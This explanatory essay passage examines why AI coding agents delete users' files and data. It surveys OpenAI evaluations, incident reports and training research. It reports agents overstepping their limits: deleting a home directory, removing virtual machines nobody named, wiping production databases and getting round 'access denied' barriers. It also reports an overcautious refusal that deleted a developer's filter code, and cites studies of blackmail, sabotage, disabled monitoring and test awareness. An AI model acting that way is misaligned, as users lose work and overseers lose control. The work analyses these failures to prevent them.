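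OpenAI also built an evaluation of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work intact. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Long sessions: perfect reversion | Long sessions: user's work preserved |
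|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 0.83 | – | – |

The largest rise in the first column, from 0.76 to 0.88, may be due in large part to prompting, because OpenAI had added instructions for Codex to clarify conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that OpenAI tested earlier models with additional prompting and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without it. OpenAI had introduced the simulated user earlier, and the score then rose only from 0.70 to 0.75, about as much as between the two previous models. OpenAI doesn't report the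 number of tasks or a margin of error. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) but 0.88 in the July card, so differences of a few hundredths may mean little.

Even a real improvement would not show which rule the models had learned, because the main danger in both the training and the evaluation is that the agent will overwrite someone else's changes. An agent could do well by following a cue rule such as "leave alone any edit you didn't make". An agent following the consequence rule would leave the same edits alone because they might exist nowhere else. The two rules would lead to different actions if the user's edit were already safe in the project's history, or if the agent were about to destroy something that nobody had touched during the task, such as an old database.

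Results from long sessions hint that the training had a narrow effect. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first evaluation, yet it preserved the user's work less often in long sessions (0.08 against 0.18). In these sessions, the agent had to revert its own changes while protecting the user's, and the earlier training had discouraged it from reverting the user's changes. OpenAI then trained its agents on this kind of task too, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53 on preservation. A cue rule would produce this pattern, in which a model improves mainly on the situations it trained on. But the agent also has to remember which of many changes were its own, so the low scores may reflect a lack of skill. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, perfect reversion rose from 0.18 to 0.52 while preservation hardly changed, which suggests that the newer model improved mostly at keeping track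 of its own work.

An agent that does nothing also preserves the user's work, so in the July card OpenAI reported how often a model completed a challenging task without overwriting anything it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, about half their scores for avoidance alone. Each model did no damage but failed the task in roughly four out of ten cases, either because it was too cautious or because it lacked the skill.

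### Tests of other kinds of destruction

The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover more than code edits. OpenAI placed four models in realistic workplace applications, such as email, project management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions was 2.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.0%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, the rate was 0.0% for all four.

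Sol's improvement with the policy is consistent with the SEAM results, in which agents paid much more attention to a danger when the user's instructions mentioned it. The improvement doesn't show that Sol worked out the consequences of its actions, since a policy that names certain kinds of action also gives the agent new cues. Astra's result without the policy is more interesting because no policy supplied those cues. But OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and the company doesn't explain how closely that training resembled these tests.

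After it finished training Astra, OpenAI built another test in which the agent ran into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the test measured persistence more than destruction. Still, a missing cue can't explain these failures, because the warning was explicit. Sol seems to have given more weight to finishing the task.

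Anthropic has also tested its models for destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports destructive rates of 18% to 25% for Claude Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 in settings based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models continued from text that Anthropic had prepared, which can steer a model towards destructive actions. The rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use and not comparable with OpenAI's.

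### The temporary directory that wasn't

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, developers reported that it had deleted their files and databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public incident database, describes significant losses among users worldwide. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had found only a handful of cases and considered them extremely rare.

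Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers, without the sandbox that normally confines its edits to the project folder and without a second model to review risky commands (quoted in Willison, 2026). GPT-5.6 tried to define a temporary directory by changing $HOME, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home directory. It then deleted the home directory, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

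Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the exact commands, but one possible cause is that agents often run each command in a fresh session, where variables return to their usual values. If an agent pointed $HOME at a temporary folder in one command and deleted $HOME in the next, the second command would erase the user's real files.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes how Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac while using the model with full access. His screenshot showed an rm -rf command, so at least one familiar warning sign seems to have been present. An agent that was careful whenever it used rm -rf would have stopped, so GPT-5.6 evidently didn't follow that rule reliably. It may have followed a subtler rule that rm -rf is fine for temporary files, which is usually sensible and which training against false alarms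 would encourage.

A simple mistake explains the deletions at least as well. The agent was wrong about what the variable contained, and a person could easily make the same error. The consequence rule would have helped, because printing the variable first would have revealed the error, but failing to check doesn't show that the agent was relying on a cue. Wide permissions made the mistake much more damaging, since the sandbox would normally have prevented the deletion.

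Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, describes one of OpenAI's responses, a filter in Codex that blocks certain destructive commands, including rm -rf $HOME, whatever permissions the user has granted. On 16 July OpenAI extended it to more forms of forced deletion. The filter is in effect a handwritten cue rule. It would raise a false alarm if $HOME pointed to a temporary folder, and it could easily miss a script that deleted the same files in another way. It is still useful because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

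According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), Codex was still using the July versions of the models on 6 August. OpenAI therefore probably made its early fixes outside the model, in the filter, the documentation and the permission settings. Even if deletions became rarer in those weeks, that wouldn't mean the model had learned to recognise the hazard.

### Three machines that nobody named

The GPT-5.6 system card, published on 9 July, had already described destructive behaviour during OpenAI's own use of the model. In one case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone.

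The warning sign in this case was a mismatch between names, which is hard to reduce to a keyword. The user's permission to delete three machines may also have made deletion in general look safe. OpenAI explains this kind of behaviour differently. It says the model is too eager to complete the task and assumes that an action is allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. It suspects that the model's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly responsible, and saw stronger effects when the system prompt emphasised persistence.

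An agent that is careful only when it sees a prohibition may be following a kind of cue rule, or it may recognise the risk but care more about finishing. OpenAI also found that Sol's written reasoning described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's did, so Sol often knew that it was about to delete something. The published account of the virtual machines, a short summary by an automated monitor, doesn't show whether Sol knew that what it was deleting was valuable.

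### Production data in a staging job and a test run

In the PocketOS incident of April 2026, an agent with a routine job in a staging environment deleted the production database and its backups. "Staging" was a misleading sign, because it usually means that nothing important is at risk. According to the headline of Chandler's report, the agent admitted to violating its guardrails. If that admission is accurate, the agent went ahead despite explicit warnings. But a model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible confession whether or not it recognised the danger at the time. Either way, wide permissions contributed, since an agent working on a staging job could delete production storage.

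eWeek describes a July 2026 case in which GPT-5.6 Sol cleared the tables of a database that turned out to hold production data. In a screenshot, the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a system work together, and they often begin by emptying the database so that every run starts from the same state. This is harmless on a test database, and the agent presumably thought it was using one.

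This incident fits the cue rule better than the others do, because running tests is routine and usually safe, and the danger depended on which database the tests were connected to. It is unclear from the public account whether the database's address or settings contained the word "production". If they did, the agent missed a familiar warning sign. Otherwise, a careful engineer might have made the same mistake, and whoever connected the tests to that database would share the blame.

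The words "temporary", "staging" and "test" all suggest safety, and each was misleading in one of these incidents. Testers should therefore vary reassuring labels as well as alarming ones, especially since sentences that sound like refusals can mislead guard models in a similar way. But this pattern could easily be an illusion, because after almost any accident somebody can find a detail that made the action look safe. An agent that treated everything with a reassuring label as dangerous would also be nearly useless.

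Other losses had nothing to do with labels. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a review of complaints about Codex, found that the model sometimes deleted a file and re-created it when it couldn't apply a change. If something interrupts the agent between those steps, the file is lost. Saving a copy first would prevent the loss. At least one other case involved an explicit warning. An agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system.

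### 547 failures

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) mention the Replit case in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* and then study failures more systematically. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports of problems and requests) from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. Three language models voted on which issues to keep, leaving 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547 as safety failures. They excluded set-up errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact.

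Destructive operations appeared in 134 of the 547 failures (24.5%). The researchers define these as irreversible commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorisation. In one example, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. Data loss was more common than destructive operations, occurring in 170 incidents. The researchers rated 326 failures as high or critical in severity. More than 65% of all failures happened during bug fixing or set-up and configuration.

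Agents got around access controls in 100 reports and lost track of earlier context or constraints in 89, though a report could belong to several categories. One agent relied on documentation that was eight days out of date and tried to overwrite a working production environment with redundant code. SEAM's agents had a related weakness, neglecting a danger they had read about several screens earlier. In these cases the agent once had the relevant information or could have obtained it, so better memory or an up-to-date record might help more than training on new hazards.

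The 24.5% figure is a share of confirmed failures, not an estimate of how often agents destroy data. The study recorded only 12 false refusals (2.2%), but misses may be less than 11 times as common as false alarms, because someone who loses weeks of work is much more likely to file a report than someone who has to answer an unnecessary question. The filtering probably widened the gap, since an unnecessary question rarely has an operational impact.

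One of the 12 false refusals was itself destructive. The agent treated a developer's username moderation filter as a violation of its safety policy and deleted the code against the developer's wishes. Such a filter usually has to list the offensive words it blocks. The agent may have reacted to those words and ignored the code's purpose, much as a chat model might refuse a harmless question about killing a computer process. This incident looks more like reliance on a cue than any of the larger ones do, although the short description leaves room for other explanations.

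### Missing comparisons

Even a much larger collection of incidents couldn't establish whether agents follow the cue rule, because it would leave out the harmless runs. Suppose users report 100 losses, and only 10 happened in places with a familiar warning sign such as "prod" in the path. If agents had carried out 900,000 deletions in places without the sign and 100,000 in places with it, the rate of loss would be one in 10,000 in both. If the deletions had been evenly divided, a deletion without the sign would have been nine times as likely to cause a loss.

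Public reports also leave out details that could help identify a cue. Al Hasan and Biswas note that the reports often omit the user's exact prompt, so they didn't try to infer the cause of each failure from prompts. Screenshots and agents' confessions are selective too, because users post the most striking part of a session, and the agents confess only after the damage.

Outsiders also know little about the training data. OpenAI has described one kind of training episode, with a simulated user, but not what other hazards its agents encountered or how often those hazards had recognisable labels. A developer could provide some of this information without releasing the data by training a simple classifier to predict which training tasks were dangerous from the request and file paths alone, and publishing its score. A high score would show that the agent could have learned a shortcut, but not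 that it did.

OpenAI already has a method that could supply most of the missing comparisons. Before releasing a model, it cuts off records of past Codex sessions partway and has the new model continue them, while another model simulates the computer's responses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did this with 54,218 internal tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also several actions that destroy nothing, such as disabling a monitoring system. Unlike the public reports, these figures include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

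A researcher could use the same method for a label-swap test by stopping a session just before a destructive command and changing "staging" to "production" throughout the record. The simulation is fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, and an agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual. This matters less when the researcher compares two versions of the same session, provided that changing the label doesn't make the agent more suspicious.

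## Training experiments that aim at general caution

Finding out whether different training would have prevented a loss requires an experiment that varies the training and keeps the test the same, because incident reports can't show this. Researchers ran many such experiments on classifiers before trying them on agents. Most of the newer experiments on language models concern deliberate misconduct rather than accidents.

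### Remedies for classifiers

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to training examples that break the pattern. A developer could sort terminal tasks into four groups, according to whether they involve a hazard and whether "prod" appears in the path. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the tasks, so a small group has little influence. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

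minimise over *θ*: max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*θ*)

where *θ* stands for the network's weights and *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average loss in group *g*. This failed at first, because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss in any group. It worked once they also kept the network from fitting the training data too closely, either by stopping early or by penalising large weights. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

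Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that giving rare groups more weight also fails in very large networks. Their analysis suggests that such networks tend to learn solutions that leave few examples to memorise, so they may follow a cue that fits most of the data and memorise the exceptions. Discarding examples from the common groups worked better, but left a smaller training set.

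Both methods require knowing the cue in advance and having examples in every group. The original 1,000 terminal tasks include no harmless "prod" data and no unmarked hazards, so no weighting could help. Somebody would have to create those tasks, much as Liu and colleagues wrote harmless requests containing sensitive words.

*Last Layer Re-Training* takes less computation. It keeps the trained network and retrains only the final layer on a small data set balanced across the groups (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*). *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that a network already learns the right feature well enough in ordinary training, but the last layer gives that feature the wrong weight. The developer needs to know the cue only to build the small balanced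 set. But when Le and colleagues tested the method on medical data, they found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to spurious cues.

Retraining the last layer could help an agent if the state of the backup is already on the screen but the agent gives it too little weight. It is less likely to help an agent that never opens the backup listing, because the network has no information about the backup to reweight.

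Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, tried to reduce shortcut learning without knowing the cue in advance. They attached a small extra network to an early layer and trained it to predict the answer from the features available there. They then adjusted the early layers until the extra network could only guess, so that the later layers had to find other features. On photographs of human activities, where the background matched the activity in every training picture, this gave a relative improvement of 3.2% over rival methods. The method suppresses easily available features, although Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature is sometimes the best one. In an agent, it might suppress the feature that represents the command `rm -rf`, which is good evidence of danger.

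### Demonstrations and reasons

Language models can also learn from text that explains why an action is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared such explanations with plain demonstrations. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, research sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average.

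The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which it had behaved well. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents in the world, and deleted the instruction before training. The new responses also avoided misconduct and more often discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers cut every data set to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

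In a third data set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave thoughtful answers, with no agents involved. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This is what one would expect if training on near-copies had taught a shortcut, though the two models differ in many other ways.

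The advice format alone was not enough. In the last step of creating the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

Two other results suggest that Claude's good behaviour had depended on surface features. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is close to a label-swap test, since the name has no effect on the harm. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of these training tasks. The users' requests stayed the same and the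 model never needed the tools, but it improved somewhat faster on the misconduct tests. The experiment changed the tools and the prompts together, so either could be responsible. Adding unused tools is easy, and developers could try it with hazards.

None of these tests involved accidental deletion. A model that writes a blackmail email has the relevant facts in its context, so training has to change how it acts on them. An agent that deletes the wrong home directory may lack information about what the command will destroy. Training on reasons such as "this would be permanent, so I listed the snapshots first" might teach the agent to check before it deletes anything, but Kutasov and colleagues did not measure that.

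### Identical examples, different lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, an Anthropic study, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. In one copy's documents, the preferences came from valuing affordable things, and in the other's, from valuing American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

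The 1,000 terminal tasks are ambiguous in the same way, so documents explaining that deletion matters when nobody can recover the data might steer an agent towards the consequence rule, even if "prod" appears in every hazardous task.

Li and colleagues also used the method to reduce misconduct by agents, again in tests where the model could protect itself or its goals by doing harm. Training on documents and then fine-tuning reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on reasoned answers without the documents reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. But with enough data, this fine-tuning alone worked about as well for Qwen3-32B.

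In another comparison, all the documents contained the same five rules. One set added the reasons for each rule, and another of the same length added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the reasons did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this misuse fell from 20% to 2% with the reasons and to 12% with the detailed rules.

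Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary fine-tuning examples can undo most of the effect of such documents on a model's choices. Their models assigned trading crews to jobs in an invented world. They could do this by following a charter that never mentions price or by choosing the cheapest crew, and both rules gave the same answer in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples. A model trained beforehand on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it in 90% of later cases where the two rules gave different answers. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with cases where the answer was the cheapest crew but the charter required another, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In chats, it still described and endorsed the charter much as before.

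Given this result, developers may gain little from training an agent on documents about irreversible loss if even a few training episodes reward the agent for ignoring such loss. But if 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of text, a modest number of well-chosen exceptions to the "prod" pattern might also have a large effect.

When a rule appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples, the largest model followed it 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. In another model, Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The charter documents then raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning. The setting was fictional, and most conditions had only one training run.

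Evidence from the developers is mixed too. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that, after reasoning training, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did no better on agent tests than models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI used a different kind of document and gave the models no safety training afterwards, so the two results don't directly conflict.

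### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the clearest evidence against the expectation from shortcut learning that a model trained on a narrow set of examples will learn something narrow. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, none of which called for insecure code. As with the cheese, the stated purpose of the examples changed what the model learned. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

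The broad change may be easier to learn than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite measurements by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang's team also tried several learning schedules, looking for a model that learned risky financial advice equally well without becoming generally misaligned, and found no strong example.

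This fits the description-length account. A pretrained model has read about many careless and malicious people, so "act like such a person" may be a short rule, while "give bad advice, but only about finance" needs an extra condition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this idea by showing that blocking a set of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning reduced general misalignment from 27.7% to zero. By analogy, "take care of people's data" might be a shorter rule for a pretrained model than one about the word "prod".

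However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early mostly avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge and the scoring threshold, and that the cause remains contested.

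Training good behaviour in one area can also improve behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, supplemented OpenAI's usual kind of training with a small amount of data rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model trained with the same amount of computing power but without that data. When the added data covered only health conversations, the model still improved on non-health tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

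There is some evidence of transfer for physical hazards too. *EnvTrap* (2026) trained a guard model for robots and tested it on two hazards missing from its training data: an object that falls when a drawer opens and an object in the path of a door. The guard helped avoid both.

These results make it less likely that an agent trained on marked hazards would learn to respond only to the word "prod". However, an agent can be careful in general without knowing which folder is irreplaceable. Training might make it more careful everywhere, reducing misses and increasing false alarms, while leaving it much more careful when it sees the word.

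### A tendency to delete, without the word

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied destructive actions directly in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's output. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model as the teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, then had it write plans for harmless tasks such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word related to deletion, and trained the student on the rest.

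Students were tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules, where the agent could either destroy something or choose a milder action. The student's first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the form of the training data, because the plans were short and went straight to one action. A student trained on equally short plans from a teacher that preferred reversible actions still chose destruction first in 6.9% of trials.

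In a second test, the agents could inspect files and accounts before acting, and their actions took effect.

| Model | Destructive action first | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the reversible teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Three students from the first experiment, whose training differed only in the random seed, had rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the tendency. A language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200, and the tool choices left in the data were milder than those of the reversible teacher. The filter itself may have left a trace, because it removed most plans for some tasks and few for others.

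So a developer can't confirm that a data set is safe just by searching it for dangerous words. Still, the students nearly always obeyed explicit prohibitions, with destruction rates of 0% to 3% in almost every condition. As in the tests with warnings, the students' behavior changed mainly when nothing in the instructions indicated the danger.

Caution also transferred, but the student became too cautious. On tasks where a policy required deletion, the student of the reversible teacher took a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter had removed only destructive plans, so the student may have copied reversible actions it saw in training. In either case, it had learned to prefer reversible actions, even when the task called for a destructive one.

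### Predicting what an action will do

An agent could instead predict each action's result and reject actions that would end badly. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another over time. An action sets one variable to a chosen value. The planner simulates three steps ahead, discards any action that would push a designated safety variable past its limit, and takes no action if none is safe.

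The first version of the work reported that a model with a built-in causal structure reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Madapathi later withdrew that claim because the model was supposed to learn which variables affect which, but had learned no links at all. The true map had eight links and the model missed all of them, but the resulting error count of eight had looked like a sign of a nearly correct map.

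The test also had a shortcut. Each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a planner could succeed without tracing indirect effects. The Transformer had trouble because the dangerous values lay outside the range used in training. When Madapathi moved those values into that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A test of whether agents understand consequences can therefore reward a much simpler skill, just as a training set can.

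In the new version, the safety variable lies downstream of the actions. The score is

(*v* − *v*<sub>oracle</sub>) / (*v*<sub>no model</sub> − *v*<sub>oracle</sub>)

where *v* is the planner's violation rate, the oracle knows the true system, and the "no model" planner assumes that actions change nothing. A score of zero is therefore as good as the oracle, and a score of one means that the predictions didn't help. With 10 variables, the causal model scored 0.25 and the best rival 0.31, a difference within the noise. The gap was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which none of the models had seen in training (0.18 against 0.28). But when the causal model had to work out for itself what the variables were, it did worse than its rivals, with a score of 0.68 for single-variable actions.

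This result modestly supports training agents to predict consequences, but the experiment involved no language models, and Madapathi told the planner which variable mattered and where its limit was. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) similarly assumes in its formal setup that the agent already knows which states to avoid. A terminal agent usually has to find out which files are irreplaceable before predictions about them are useful. *DreamGuard* (2026) brings the idea closer to language-model agents, with a guard that predicts both immediate harm and risk that builds up over several steps. Predicting the risk that builds up could help with delayed losses, such as those from shortening the time a company keeps its backups.

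### A training set of 2,000 episodes

These experiments suggest a way to train agents on hazards. Nobody has tested the design below, and its numbers are illustrative. It has 2,000 episodes, with some in each of the four cells.

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| "prod" in the path | 300 episodes: customer records with no other copy | 700 episodes: disposable data, such as a cache that the system rebuilds every night |
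| No "prod" in the path | 300 episodes: irreplaceable files with ordinary names | 700 episodes: files with a tested backup |

Hazards make up 30% of each row, so the word does not predict danger. By the earlier description-length calculation, the consequence rule would become worth learning after about 570 episodes. The developer would have to balance other cues in the same way, including commands and server names, and generate all four cells with the same script.

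A program scores each episode by its final state, checking whether the job is done and whether everything on a hidden list of valuable items still exists somewhere. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. The agent gets 1 point for finishing without a loss, 0.7 if it finished without a loss but asked an unnecessary question, and −5 for destroying something irreplaceable. Checking backups subtracts 0.02 points because it takes time.

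| Policy | Average score, original 1,000 tasks | Average score, new 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Never take care | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Ask when "prod" is in the path | 1.00 | about 0 |
| Always ask | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Check, then ask only if there is a hazard | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On the original tasks, the cue rule scores slightly higher than checking because it avoids the penalty for the check, but in the new set checking is clearly the best policy. The penalty for unnecessary questions also matters, since without it an agent that always asked would score 1.00 and have no reason to check.

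No training path contains a reassuring word such as "temp" or "old", the sort of label that may have misled agents in some of the reported accidents. The test uses 300 new scenarios, each in four versions that combine either "temp" or a neutral name with either a working backup or none. If training reduced the effect of "prod" but not of "temp", the agent would have learned to disregard one word. If it reduced both, the agent would probably have learned something more general. The developer should compare the agent with one trained on 2,000 episodes in which "prod" marks every hazard, and repeat both training runs with several random seeds, given how much Dang and colleagues' students varied.

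The first drawback of balancing the cells is lost training signal. If the episodes came from real records with the proportions in the earlier workplace example, the developer would need 3,000 records to find 300 unmarked hazards, and would then discard 1,000 of the records to balance the cells. If unmarked hazards made up only 1% of records, the developer would need 30,000 and discard 28,000. Writing new episodes avoids this loss but makes the data less realistic.

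At first, the agent would also learn nothing from many episodes. Suppose it takes care in 5% of its attempts at unmarked hazards, and the training method compares four attempts at each episode. In about 81% of these episodes, all four attempts would destroy the data, so only about 56 of the 300 would contain any difference to learn from. Sixteen attempts per episode would raise that to about 168 but require four times the computation. Scoring errors could also seriously disrupt training. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, changing 2% of the examples reversed the model's behaviour, and 2% of this set is only 40 episodes.

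The second drawback is false alarms. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small models on ordinary but risky requests, such as deleting files to free up disk space, and tested them on tasks left out of training. Safety improved greatly, and 84% of the gain survived later training for helpfulness. But across all the training configurations, safer models were less helpful, with a strong correlation (*R*² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once didn't avoid the trade-off, even though some runs in the training data had gathered information first and then done the job safely. This may be partly because Plaut had fewer suitable examples for the combined goal. The penalty for unnecessary questions is meant to help the 2,000 episodes improve on this result, but it might not be enough.

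Balancing the word "prod" could also remove useful evidence when the agent cannot check. Under this scoring, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a hazard is above about 5%. If 10% of "prod" folders and 1% of other folders were irreplaceable, an agent that couldn't check should ask only about the "prod" folders. An agent trained on the balanced set would have learned to expect hazards in 30% of episodes with or without the word, so it would probably ask about every folder. In 1,000 deletions outside "prod" folders, it would ask 990 unnecessary questions and prevent ten losses. The scoring would deduct 297 points for those questions, compared with 60 for the ten losses, so asking would be worthwhile only if the developer valued lost data about five times as highly as the scoring does.
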